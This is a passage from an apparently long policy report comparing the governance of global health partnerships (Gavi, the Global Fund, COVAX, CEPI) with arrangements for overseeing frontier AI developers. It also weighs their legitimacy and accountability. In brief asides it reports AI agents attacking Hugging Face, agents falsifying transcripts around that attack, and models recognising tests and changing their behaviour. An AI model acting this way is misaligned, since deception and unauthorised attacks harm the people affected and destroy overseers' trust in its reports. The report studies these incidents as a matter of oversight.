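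These donors probably have the most influence over which groups exist and what they study. Nothing above shows that they dictate what the groups publish, and some groups they fund criticise developers harshly. A wealthy donor who fears AI may also fund work that no government would. But a union that wants to know how AI monitoring affects warehouse workers may find no funder, even if several are interested in a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

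Groups that criticise a developer can also face burdensome legal demands. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profits, including The Midas Project and Encode, during its legal fight with Elon Musk. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics, a legitimate question for some of them. The groups saw the demands for documents as intimidation. Even a subpoena with a good legal basis can take up weeks of a small organisation's time.

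Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding, more technical expertise in government and civil society, and better access to policymaking for civil society. Governments could apply these recommendations to the Paris Call's evaluation framework by paying non-profits a fixed amount to take part, whatever position they took. This would help groups that can't otherwise afford to send an engineer to technical meetings.

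## What do global health partnerships show?

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria gives civil society three of the 20 votes on its board, which decides how to spend billions of dollars on health programmes in poorer countries. Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, which pays for vaccines in such countries, gives vaccine makers two of its board's 27 votes. Both public-private partnerships have spent more than twenty years working out how to share power with businesses and critics.

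The experience of global health partnerships applies only partly to AI. Health partnerships mostly pay companies to supply a product, so a vaccine maker that cooperates with Gavi sells more vaccines. AI safety arrangements mostly involve asking companies to hold a product back, and a developer that delays a model loses sales.

### How the two boards divide their votes

Gavi's board has 18 seats for institutions and interest groups, nine for independent individuals and one for its chief executive, who has no vote (Gavi, 2026). The Global Fund's bylaws provide for 20 voting and eight non-voting board members (Global Fund, 2022).

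| Group | Votes at Gavi | Votes at the Global Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | 5 | 8 |
| Governments of countries that receive support | 5 | 7 |
| International organisations | 3 (WHO, UNICEF, World Bank) | 0 |
| Private foundations | 1 (Gates Foundation) | 1 |
| Companies | 2, both for vaccine manufacturers | 1, for the private sector as a whole |
| Civil society | 1 | 3 |
| Research institutes | 1 | 0 |
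| Independent individuals | 9 | 0 |

*The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (Klabbers, 2025) traces vaccine manufacturers' seats on Gavi's board to how the alliance began. In the late 1990s, companies were selling new children's vaccines that poor countries could not afford. At a World Bank summit in 1998, an industry representative asked why firms should invest hundreds of millions of dollars in an AIDS vaccine when nobody was buying existing vaccines for developing countries. The Gates Foundation then offered $750 million over five years, and manufacturers had seats on Gavi's board from its first meeting in October 1999.

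A donor government can lose its seat on Gavi's board by not paying. Devex's *Scoop* reported that the United States had dropped off the board because it had not yet pledged any money. Donors divide their five board seats among themselves according to how much each has committed. Countries that receive vaccines can't gain influence this way. They have asked for stronger representation, more leadership roles on committees and greater diversity among the independent members, according to Gavi's *Governance Committee Chair Report* (2026). Gavi will consider these requests further when an outside firm evaluates its board.

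### When a supplier sits on the board

Gavi pays for vaccines that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buys for nearly all the countries Gavi supports. The manufacturers' two representatives therefore help govern one of their industry's largest customers. In June 2026, a Gavi committee recommended Mahima Datla, who runs the Indian vaccine company Biological E, for the seat that represents manufacturers in developing countries.

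Until 2009 Gavi largely avoided conflicts of interest by having two boards. Companies and other interested parties discussed strategy on one, while independent people on the other decided what to fund. After the boards merged, Gavi needed stricter rules. In 2011 it sent the manufacturers' representatives out of the room before the board discussed paying for vaccines against more diseases. The representatives objected that the board needed their knowledge, for example of how long production takes, and that other members also had a financial interest in the result. Gavi later let them stay, make a statement and answer questions, but not vote.

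The same rule now covers any organisation that might receive money from a decision, including WHO and UNICEF. Klabbers reports a common view among international organisations that only bodies that stand to profit can have a conflict of interest. Gavi's broader rule seems better, since an agency that wants a larger budget can be biased too. Manufacturers also gave up some power in 2012. They stayed on Gavi's board but chose not to seek reappointment to its Executive Committee, where the industry had held a seat since 2008, according to Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI “strengthens governance structure”* (2012).

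Gavi and UNICEF got lower prices even though suppliers sat on Gavi's board. Agreements with two manufacturers in 2012 cut the price of rotavirus vaccine by two-thirds. A year later an Indian company agreed to sell a five-in-one vaccine for $1.19 a dose, compared with an earlier average of $2.17. In return, the companies got prepayments, longer contracts or guaranteed sales. A board without manufacturers might have bargained harder, but competing bids at least gave Gavi a way to check what a vaccine should cost.

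### One vote at the Global Fund

The Global Fund's board tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, any voting member can call a vote. The 20 voting members are divided into two groups of ten, and a motion needs the support of two-thirds of the members present in each group. The donor group has the eight donor seats, the private foundation and the private sector. The implementer group has the seven developing-country seats and three civil society seats: a non-governmental organisation from a developed country, one from a developing country, and a representative of people living with HIV, tuberculosis or malaria.

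The Global Fund's board was due to choose an executive director at the end of October 2026. Under its procedure, members award points to the candidates and drop the one with the fewest each round until one is left, then vote yes or no on that person. The candidate needs two-thirds of the donor members and two-thirds of the implementer members. If all 20 members attend, ten from each group, that means at least seven votes from each, so four members of either group can block the appointment. A candidate with nine donor votes and six implementer votes would lose with 15 of the 20, even though 14 votes split evenly would be enough to win.

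Absences can reduce the number of members needed to block a motion. The board can meet with only six members of each group, and then three members of one group are enough. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no, because the rule counts everyone present.

The board can also approve a motion, including one to award a grant, without a vote unless four members of one group object. Stopping a motion to refuse funding takes four objections from each group, or eight in total.

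When all ten implementers attend, a decision needs seven of their votes. The three civil society members can block it if one developing-country government joins them. The seven governments can provide the required votes without civil society, but only if they all agree. In the donor group, the private sector's representative would need three allies to block a decision.

The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) describes how one of the board's civil society members used its seat in July 2026. In the coming grant cycle, 35 countries will receive their last Global Fund grants for at least one disease. The delegation and several others called for much more help for countries that are about to lose support. When the board debated how to make itself more efficient, many members warned that smaller delegations, or more work outside formal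 meetings, could hurt groups with little money or technical support.

The delegation's account describes what the delegation argued for much more clearly than what it changed, so the account is weak evidence of influence. But the delegation wrote it for civil society groups that had not attended, which gave them a chance to judge how their representative had used its seat.

### Who ran the Accelerator?

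In April 2020, WHO, the president of France, the president of the European Commission and the Gates Foundation launched the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-A). Its purpose was to speed up the development of COVID-19 tests, treatments and vaccines and to share them fairly among countries.

ACT-A was not a legal entity. WHO, Gavi and CEPI (the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development) led its vaccine arm, COVAX. Other organisations led the work on treatments, tests and health systems. Donors gave money directly to these organisations, whose own boards were responsible for how they used it. A Facilitation Council, co-chaired by South Africa and Norway, appeared at the top of ACT-A's official diagram but had no authority to make decisions or supervise the organisations.

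*Governing the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator* (Moon, Armstrong and colleagues, 2022) found no sign that the government of any low- or middle-income country helped create the Accelerator (ACT-A) or initially govern it. Three pharmaceutical industry associations were among the initial partners. Poorer countries later gained seats on the Facilitation Council, but not in the Principals Group, where the leading organisations and the industry associations met. Civil society got a standing invitation to the Principals Group in June 2021, more than a year after ACT-A's launch.

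Civil society representatives had complained that February about secretive decisions, writing that some countries were "learning about their COVAX allocations from press announcements", according to Erdem Türkelli and De Falco (2025), in *Human Rights Accountability in Global Health Multi-Stakeholder Partnerships*. A health ministry would struggle to plan a vaccination campaign without knowing its allocation in advance.

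### COVAX and the two billion doses

COVAX planned to buy vaccines for most of the world. Gavi would sign contracts with manufacturers on behalf of 177 participating countries. Rich countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. Buying together would give COVAX more bargaining power. A group of independent experts would check that COVAX shared the doses fairly.

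Rich countries undermined this plan by signing their own contracts before COVAX had the money to compete, and some governments restricted exports. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021. *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity* (de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng, 2022) reports that COVAX delivered 910 million, or about 46% of the target. Of these, 543 million were donated, mainly by governments with more vaccine than they needed, and COVAX bought the other 367 million. By the end of 2021, 8.5% of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with more than three-quarters in high- and upper-middle-income countries.

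Many donors were also slow to keep their promises. By the end of 2021 the United States had delivered 43% of the doses it had pledged and the United Kingdom 22%, while Belgium, Denmark and Sweden had met their commitments for that year. More than half of the doses donated through COVAX arrived in the last six weeks of 2021, and according to WHO's director-general, two-thirds of donated doses had less than three months of shelf life left. COVAX had asked for early, predictable deliveries with no conditions on who received them, but it had no effective way to penalise donors who ignored the request.

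COVAX did better against its narrower target of 950 million doses for the 92 poorer countries. By December 2021, 833 million doses had gone to them, or 88% of the target, according to 3ie, a non-profit that led part of the official evaluation. (de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng count 819 million.) According to an evaluation summary from Gavi, COVAX got the lowest prices on the market for poorer countries, but early in the pandemic it had too little market power to shape supply as it had hoped. Gavi reports that COVAX had delivered nearly 1.9 billion doses by the end of 2022, close to its original target but about a year late.

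### Two studies of accountability

Moon and colleagues studied ACT-A through English-language press releases and the documents they referred to, published between the end of 2019 and May 2021. They selected ten key documents and judged ACT-A on participation, transparency and accountability, three principles from its founding statement. They found that the organisations' roles were unclear, so it was hard to tell who was accountable to whom. Several bodies made binding decisions, and no central body coordinated them. It was almost impossible to tell what role governments played, even though ACT-A depended on billions of dollars of public money.

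Public documents show how little an outsider could learn about ACT-A, but not whether people inside it knew who was in charge. The research also ended before COVAX had delivered most of its doses. A later external evaluation surveyed people with a stake in ACT-A, and almost two-thirds of respondents thought nobody should copy its operating model, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’*. Respondents still gave COVAX 7.5 out of 10 for improving access to vaccines in the 92 poorer countries, the survey's highest rating.

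Erdem Türkelli and De Falco reviewed research and other public documents from 2020 to 2025 to assess whether ACT-A's members had clear duties, whether they had to justify their decisions to the people affected, and whether anyone could enforce human rights standards against them. They found serious weaknesses in all three areas. ACT-A published some data on deliveries but rarely checked its conduct against its promises, and it set up no procedure of its own for people to seek a remedy. COVAX had a scheme to compensate people in poorer countries who suffered serious side effects, but there was no comparable scheme for deaths among people waiting for a vaccine.

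They recommend that partnerships and foundations have at least the same duty to respect human rights as businesses, that an independent body hold them to account, and that governments prefer intergovernmental solutions to multi-stakeholder ones. The last recommendation is the hardest to accept, because the governments that bought up the early supplies and restricted exports would also run an intergovernmental system. Such a system would help only if it could bind its richest members.

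Neither study tested whether better governance would have produced more doses. A perfectly transparent COVAX would still have lacked cash in mid-2020, when rich countries were signing contracts. But recipients with a vote might have resisted shipments of doses that were about to expire, and with a published record of decisions, they would have known what to expect.

### CEPI's contracts

CEPI can influence companies more directly, because it can make access to vaccines a condition of its funding. Governments and foundations launched it in 2017 to fund vaccines against diseases such as Lassa fever, whose vaccines have few customers able to pay. CEPI usually pays for development in stages as the company reaches agreed goals. In return, the company promises to supply the vaccine at an affordable price to people who need it in an outbreak. If the company can't or won't, CEPI may be able to pass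 the project's results to another manufacturer under a "public health licence".

CEPI can demand more from companies that need its money more. During the pandemic it promised up to $388 million to Novavax, a small American company that then agreed to supply COVAX. It gave Moderna only about $1 million, while the US government was giving Moderna billions, so CEPI had little say over where Moderna's doses went.

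A contract also gives the parties a way to settle disputes. Gavi had paid Novavax nearly $700 million in advance for COVAX doses, most of which it never received. Each side blamed the other, and they went to arbitration. In 2024 Novavax agreed to a settlement worth up to $475 million, which protected some of the donors' money but came too late to vaccinate anyone during the emergency.

Most of the people interviewed for *‘I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised’* (2025), a case study of COVAX, thought COVAX's governance lacked accountability, but some from the private sector replied that contracts already ensured it. Contracts do make the signatories accountable to each other. But patients, who aren't parties to these contracts, and health ministries that haven't signed them usually can't enforce them and may not even be allowed to read them.

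A seat on CEPI's board could partly make up for this. Devex's *CEPI external review recommends civil society and LMIC representatives* reports that reviewers praised CEPI's commitment to fair access during the pandemic but suggested adding someone from civil society or another low- or middle-income country. Under CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2025), the board must take account of the views of governments, industry, civil society and others, but none of its advisory bodies can tell it what to do.

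### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

Influenza vaccine makers sign contracts with WHO because they want virus samples. In early 2007 Indonesia disclosed that it had stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus. Its government objected that companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. After four years of negotiations, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. It works like this:

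1. National laboratories send samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic to a network that WHO coordinates.
2. A company that wants samples from the network must first sign a contract with WHO.
3. A vaccine or antiviral manufacturer chooses at least two commitments from a list of six. It can, for example, donate at least 10% of its vaccine production during a pandemic, reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.
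4. Companies that use the network also pay a yearly contribution. Together they owe $28 million a year, half of what the network was estimated to cost to run, and the money helps countries to prepare for and respond to a pandemic.

A company that chose the first two of these options and made 500 million doses in a pandemic would have to donate 50 million and offer WHO another 50 million at affordable prices. WHO already has promises from most of the large flu vaccine makers, whereas COVAX had to find its doses after rich countries had signed their contracts.

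Nobody knows whether companies would keep these promises, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. A government might also ban exports from these companies' factories, as some did with COVID-19 vaccines. WHO's position is also weakening, because a laboratory can now build a flu virus from its published genetic sequence, and a company that never receives a physical sample may not have to sign an agreement. The framework covers only flu. The WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025 aims to create a similar exchange for other pathogens, but governments left the details to a separate annex.

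### What a veto does in AI

A rule like the Global Fund's could stop developers from outvoting the public's representatives in an AI body, and stop those representatives from imposing tests that no developer could carry out. But the effect of a veto depends on what happens when the two groups disagree. At the Global Fund, if the board can't agree on a grant, the Fund keeps the money.

Suppose an AI board had ten votes for developers and ten for the public's representatives, and each decision needed seven votes from each group. If every new model required the board's approval, four of the public's representatives could block a release. If developers could release models unless the board voted to stop them, four developers could let a dangerous model through. The seats and majorities would be the same in both cases, so an AI body would need to decide whether release requires approval before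 it argued about seats. The Global Fund has done something similar by making it harder to block a refusal than to block a grant.

### Speaking without voting

A body that governs frontier AI safety could adopt Gavi's rule that a supplier may speak but not vote on decisions that affect its income. The body would need to learn from developers about their models, just as Gavi needed to learn from vaccine manufacturers how long production takes.

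However, developers have a stake in almost every question about thresholds, tests and release, so they would rarely get to vote. Gavi can still decide without the manufacturers because 25 other board members have votes. A body that developers founded and funded, such as the Standards Authority that three of them are planning, might have few people left to vote. A developer can also have a conflict of interest over a rival's model, since it may gain if the board holds that model back.

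Gavi's other members can also check what a manufacturer tells them. They can compare bids, and UNICEF buys only vaccines that meet WHO's quality standards. An AI board would need its own engineers, or government testers with enough access, to check a developer's claim that a safeguard was unworkable.

### Deciding in an emergency

A body can act quickly and still make clear who decides. An early internal review of ACT-A treated weak accountability as the trade-off for a fast response, and AI developers could make the same argument more forcefully because AI accidents can unfold much faster than a pandemic. But at the Global Fund, the chair and vice-chair can together take urgent decisions between board meetings, and the chair decides if they disagree. They must tell the board immediately, explain why the matter was urgent and report in full at the next meeting.

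An AI body could let one or two officials order a pause on the same terms. Their job would be harder than that of the Global Fund's leaders, who mostly make decisions about an organisation they already run, because the AI officials would be giving orders to another organisation's laboratory. They would need legal power over the laboratory and immediate access to its records. They would also have to learn about the problem in time, when even OpenAI took days to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face.

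### Counting what matters

COVAX's failure was public because anyone could compare the 910 million doses it delivered with its target of two billion. AI safety has no equivalent measure, since a year without a catastrophe may only be luck.

An AI body could still count smaller things, such as the share of hacking tests run with monitors switched on, or the share of serious incidents that developers reported on time. It would have to define each figure in advance, because the choice of target can change how successful a programme looks. COVAX achieved 46% of its target for the world but 88% of its target for poorer countries. Companies might also concentrate on whatever the body counted. A vaccine dose that meets WHO's standards is useful even if the company made it only for the money, but a developer could monitor every test and ignore what the monitors detected.

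### Could governments pay developers to hold back?

Gavi showed how public money can make an unprofitable product worth supplying. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to encourage companies to make pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries. A manufacturer that signed a ten-year contract agreed to charge at most $3.50 a dose and received another $3.50 on roughly the first 20% of its doses. If it sold 100 million doses at that price, it would receive $350 million from sales and about $70 million in extra payments.

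Governments could use the same method to buy safety products. For example, they could promise to pay for a tool that reliably detects deceptive models, or for repairs to software flaws that AI has found. As with a vaccine, the buyer could test the product before paying.

Paying a developer not to release a model would work much less well. The government could not easily tell whether the company would have released it anyway, and a company might start a risky project in the hope of getting paid to stop. The payments could also cost billions of dollars, since a leading model may earn that much. Attaching conditions to something developers need is more promising, and is roughly how the flu framework works.

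### What could take the place of virus samples?

No AI body controls anything comparable to WHO's virus samples. Computing power, public contracts and market access could each provide some of the same leverage over companies.

| What companies want | Who can set conditions | How a company could avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Flu virus samples | WHO, through a network of laboratories | Build the virus from published genetic data |
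| Computing power | Governments, chip makers and cloud companies | Use chips it already owns, or train models more efficiently |
| Public contracts | Government buyers | Do without the government's business |
| Market access | Legislators and regulators | Sell elsewhere, or keep the model for internal use |

Computing power is the closest match. Very few companies can make the advanced chips that frontier developers use, and developers keep needing more. A supplier could therefore set conditions again with each order, such as requiring the developer to let inspectors see how it uses the chips. These conditions would also cover models still in training, before anyone could release or misuse them.

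However, flu samples come from public laboratories that agreed to share them under common rules. Chips are private property, and some developers, such as Google, design their own. Chip makers have little reason to turn away a large customer, and antitrust law may prevent them from agreeing to do so together. Governments would probably have to impose the conditions. The United States already controls exports of advanced chips but would need other powers to set safety terms for domestic use. More efficient training would also weaken control through chips, much as genetic sequencing is weakening WHO's control through flu samples.

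Public contracts are easier to start with because a government can usually choose what it buys. It could require a developer to report incidents within five days or accept outside testing. But CEPI's experience with Moderna suggests that a small payment wins few concessions. In 2025 the US Defense Department offered four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is 1% of a year's sales for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. A buyer can also use its bargaining power to weaken safeguards, as the department tried with Anthropic in 2026. Published terms that apply to every supplier would make that harder.

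Market access gives governments more bargaining power, because few developers want to give up a market the size of the EU. A legislature can apply the same conditions to every seller, including companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement. But a developer can still stay out of the market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Losing a market also does little to restrain a developer that uses its most dangerous model only internally.

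Conditions on computing power would probably work better for those internal models, though they would be harder to set up. Governments would also need to agree on the conditions while they still control something developers need. WHO signed its flu contracts before a pandemic, when companies wanted its samples and no rich country was outbidding it for their vaccines.

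## Who gave these arrangements authority, and who can call them to account?

A government that controls the supply of chips can make a developer accept its conditions, but that doesn't show it has the right to set them. Similarly, developers decide how much risk to take with their models because they own them, but most of the people who share the risk never agreed to that. Political theorists have developed several tests for judging such authority, mostly with bodies such as the European Union and the World Bank in mind.

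### Participation and results

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, separates two reasons for accepting a decision. A decision has input-oriented legitimacy when it reflects what people want, as expressed through their participation, and output-oriented legitimacy when its results serve their interests well. A parliament relies mainly on the first kind and a central bank on the second.

People who participate in a decision may still disagree, because they want different things. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, describes two responses: seeking the widest possible agreement among those affected, or following the majority. If an AI body needed wide agreement, a few developers could block a testing rule that everyone else wanted. If it followed the majority, most countries could accept a risk on behalf of the few that had voted against it.

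In later work, Scharpf relates the two kinds of legitimacy to two views of government: as an agent that carries out people's wishes, and as a trustee that looks after their interests. Developers who set their own danger thresholds are at best trustees, and the public did not appoint them.

*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds a third test, throughput, which concerns how efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation the decision-making process is. The EU's Code of Practice raised this kind of question when large developers got separate workshops with its drafters.

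### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) offers a more detailed test. It defines a legitimate institution as one with the right to rule, which includes making rules and using penalties or rewards to secure compliance. People can be wrong about whether an institution has this right, so a popular institution isn't necessarily legitimate.

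They reject three simpler tests of legitimacy. The consent of states is not enough, because many states abuse their own citizens and so lack the legitimacy to give an institution any. The consent of democratic states is better, but a weak democracy may join an institution only because staying out would harm it too much. Global democracy is not feasible, because there is no worldwide political community to run it.

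Their own standard has three parts:

1. Democratic states that respect people's rights continue to consent to the institution.
2. The institution does not persist in serious injustices, provides benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed, and generally follows its own procedures and goals.
3. It gives outsiders enough reliable information to judge all this, and to argue for changes in its goals and in who can hold it to account.

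An institution can pass without being fully just, because people disagree about justice and need working institutions to make progress toward it. It can even fall short on one or two criteria in the second part if the alternatives are bad enough and it has the means and the will to improve. But Buchanan and Keohane presume an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need. They compare outsiders to someone buying a used car from a seller who won't let a mechanic examine it.

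This standard was meant for bodies that states create, such as the World Trade Organization. Keohane later adapted it for places without a strong government or a genuine democratic public. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that the requirements for legitimacy depend on the communities that must accept an institution's authority and on wider social norms. The standard may therefore not fit a company's safety framework exactly. But its requirement to provide information seems even more important there, because voters have less control over a company than over an institution their government helped create.

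### Answering to whom?

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* divides accountability into three stages. First, a decision-maker must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. Second, the forum must be able to ask questions. Third, the forum can pass judgement, and the decision-maker may face consequences. These can be informal, such as bad publicity, and a body other than the forum can impose them. For example, an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to act.

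Bovens doesn't count transparency alone as accountability, because a company can publish a report without any particular forum examining it. He also excludes consultation, because it happens before a decision. A decision-maker can impose the obligation to explain on itself, as in a voluntary audit, but it has no such obligation if it is free to give any account it likes. A developer that invites an evaluator in and then redacts the report falls somewhere between these two cases.

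In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) distinguish two models of accountability. Decision-makers are judged by the people who entrusted them with power in the delegation model, and by the people affected by their decisions in the participation model. The World Bank's officers consider themselves accountable because they answer to their superiors and ultimately to the states that empowered them. Campaigners disagree because the Bank does not answer to the poor people affected by its policies. Similarly, if an AI company's agents broke into someone's server, the chief executive could give the board a full account while the server's owner heard nothing.

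Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability from forcing someone to stop. Accountability requires a standard and a judge that both sides recognise. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, before its new testing framework existed, it limited the company's power but did little to make the company accountable.

### Five arrangements compared

The table applies these tests to five arrangements as they stood in early December 2026. The licensed private regulator is the kind proposed by Ball and by Hadfield and Clark.

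| Arrangement | Public participation | Good results | Buchanan and Keohane's standard | Bovens's three stages | Who can hold decision-makers to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | None | Mixed | Falls short | Weak | Mainly directors and shareholders |
| White House Accord | Very little | Too early to tell | Falls short | Mostly inside the company | Mainly directors |
| Government testing agreement | Indirect | Good at finding risks | Partly meets it | For the institute, not the developer | The institute's own government |
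| Paris Call | Indirect | Too early to tell | Partly meets it | Absent | Nobody in particular |
| Licensed private regulator | Indirect | Untested | Could meet it | Present on paper | The licensing body |

Company staff write a safety framework and directors approve it, so the public takes no part. OpenAI's framework slowed work on Astra but did not prevent the Hugging Face attack. Frameworks fall short of Buchanan and Keohane's standard because outsiders usually see too little to tell whether a company follows its own rules. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its framework, so Bovens's stages of accountability are present there, but they are weak because the company chose the rules. Executives answer mainly to directors and shareholders for day-to-day decisions.

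An elected president signed the White House Accord, but Congress never voted on it. The accord is too new to have results, and it discloses too little because its reports go only to company boards. Directors are the main people who can hold a signatory to account, since they can question executives and demand fixes, while outsiders have little recourse.

Voters have an indirect say in testing agreements because elected governments run the institutes. The agreements have helped officials find risks, as AISI did with Claude Mythos Preview. They partly meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard, since AISI publishes detailed findings but NIST has not explained who controls the results of American tests. Legislators can question an institute about its work, but a developer that refuses to submit a model doesn't have to tell them why.

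Most of the countries that signed the Paris Call are democracies, so their citizens had an indirect say. This meets Buchanan and Keohane's requirement for the consent of democracies, but outsiders do not yet have the promised evaluation findings. The Call dates from November and has had no time to produce results. Signatories don't have to report to any particular forum, so the Call fails at Bovens's first stage and nobody in particular can hold them to account for breaking it.

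Voters would have an indirect say because a legislature would set up the licensing system for private regulators. No legislature has tried the full scheme. A private regulator could meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard if the law made it publish its findings and reasons. On paper, the licensing body could demand an explanation, investigate and revoke the licence. It would be the main check on the regulator, since Ball's safe harbour would limit lawsuits.

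### Do the laboratories' commitments fail?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) rates six arrangements on six qualities as strong, adequate, strained or failing. AI laboratories' voluntary commitments do worst, failing on four qualities, including legitimacy and accountability. These commitments include the 2023 White House promises, the Seoul commitments and companies' own frameworks. Rost rates US regulation of medical devices that use AI as adequate on legitimacy and strong on accountability.

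Rost argues that the laboratories lack legitimacy because they define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results without democratic authorisation. They also lack accountability because all three of Bovens's stages are missing: companies choose what to disclose, no forum can make them justify their decisions, and nobody can impose consequences. For example, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, no outside body could object.

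The claim about consequences was already too strong in April. California could fine large developers under SB 53 for breaking their own frameworks, if it sought the penalty in court, but Rost discusses the law only as a rule on reporting incidents. On Rost's scale, an arrangement fails if any of Bovens's stages is absent and is strained if a stage is badly impaired. A large developer's framework should therefore move up from failing to strained where such a law applies. The EU's enforcement powers and METR's access to Anthropic have since strengthened the case for that change. The Accord would probably still fail, because it gives no forum outside the company the right to question a signatory.

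The verdict on legitimacy holds up better, though Rost applies the scale unevenly. British ministers created AISI and American officials negotiated the 2023 commitments, both without legislation, yet Rost rates AISI as strained and the commitments as failing. The best justification for the difference is that AISI is a public body. By that reasoning, the Accord would also be rated as failing, because a president's signature did not put a public body in charge of the companies' controls.

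AISI's rating of adequate on accountability describes the institute, not the developers, because it rests mainly on AISI's published work and on scrutiny by Parliament. Rost points out that if a developer refuses to provide a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

Rost's most original point is that disclosure stops working as models become more capable. A model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, so even an evaluator with full access could reach the wrong conclusion. And when a company designs, runs and interprets its own tests, there is no independent overseer to use the information. The transcripts that agents falsified around the Hugging Face attack support the first point, but METR discovered the falsifications by reading records that OpenAI had disclosed.

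Much of the secrecy in 2026 was also about competition, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment. Rost writes that finding a highly capable AI system behind ordinary commercial secrecy, which disclosure could fix, would count against the theory. The redactions come close to that, but they don't refute the theory, because Rost accepts that several kinds of secrecy can occur together. They suggest, though, that disclosure can still achieve a lot.

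Rost acknowledges the paper's other limits. One person gave all the ratings, and six cases are too few to establish causes. The laboratories have both the most capable models and the weakest rules, so the comparison can't show which of the two explains their poor ratings.

### The case for provisional private authority

Suppose a developer sets strict thresholds, tests its models competently and stops a dangerous one within an afternoon, while a legislature would need two years to write a rule. If people refused to accept the developer's authority until the legislature acted, everyone would be less safe. The developer would also have expertise that a new public agency lacked.

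Buchanan and Keohane partly support this defence. They warn against rejecting a good institution because it falls short of the ideal, and they allow a flawed one to count as legitimate when the alternatives are worse. In the United States in 2023, the realistic alternative to voluntary commitments was probably no commitments.

The main reply is that companies that ask to be judged by their results also control the evidence, so outsiders cannot verify most of those results. If a company privately stops a dangerous model, for example, outsiders cannot tell that the model ever existed.

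An engineer may know best how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but that expertise doesn't settle how much of this risk other people should bear. As Rost notes, the political theorist Robert Dahl argued that democratic decisions have an authority that doesn't depend on expertise alone.

The need to act quickly is a good reason to let a developer's staff pause an activity after an alert, but a poor reason to let the company decide alone when to resume or write its own thresholds, which takes months.

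Defenders can answer that full openness would help thieves and competitors. Buchanan and Keohane accept that transparency sometimes does harm, but they put the burden of proof on those who want secrecy. A reviewer bound by confidentiality could check sensitive evidence without publishing it, provided the developer didn't choose the reviewer.

Outsiders can also influence a company without knowing everything. When journalists, researchers and campaigners each hold a few facts, insiders can't predict when someone will put them together, so they have more reason to behave well. Buchanan and Keohane call this "productive uncertainty". For example, after press reports about its agents' use of a German wiki, OpenAI had to explain why it had kept quiet. This pressure works less well for events that leave no trace outside the company.

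The case for provisionally accepting the companies' authority has also weakened since 2023. It depends on there being no better alternative and on the companies being willing to correct their faults. California and the EU have shown that binding rules are feasible, and four leading developers have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Nobody has said what would end the companies' authority, so it is hard to call it provisional.

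### Belfield's allied partnership

Governments could also help build frontier AI themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and companies. The partners would order advanced chips, build a secure computing cluster in the United States and train a model there as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would build larger clusters and gradually bring in private projects. The partnership would have first claim on the best chips, so companies outside it would find it hard to train frontier models.

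Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a project by one country, with 1 as the best:

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield argues that neither a company nor a single country should make decisions that could affect all of humanity. Several democratic governments acting together would have more legitimacy, he argues, and they would have to share evidence and justify the project to their publics. Allies would also make it harder for one leader to misuse the technology in secret. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

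A single frontier project could need hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing infrastructure. Replacing about four projects with one would also concentrate power and could discourage different approaches to AI. Strict security might mean intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel and work in windowless rooms, which would make it harder to recruit researchers. Belfield also warns that secrecy can suppress debate, as it did during Cold War arms races.

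The proposal's claim to legitimacy is weakest on decision-making. Belfield considers consensus and majority voting but thinks they could cause gridlock or leave Washington outvoted. He expects the US government to make the main decisions and to notify or consult its partners, who could object or leave. An ally that had spent billions of dollars could therefore threaten to quit but could not vote against a dangerous training run. Allies would still have more influence than they have over a private company, but much less than the phrase "allied partnership" suggests.

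The case also depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. If more efficient training methods let many more companies reach the frontier, controlling the best chips would no longer bring most of the risky work into one project.

### Countries with no developer and no seat

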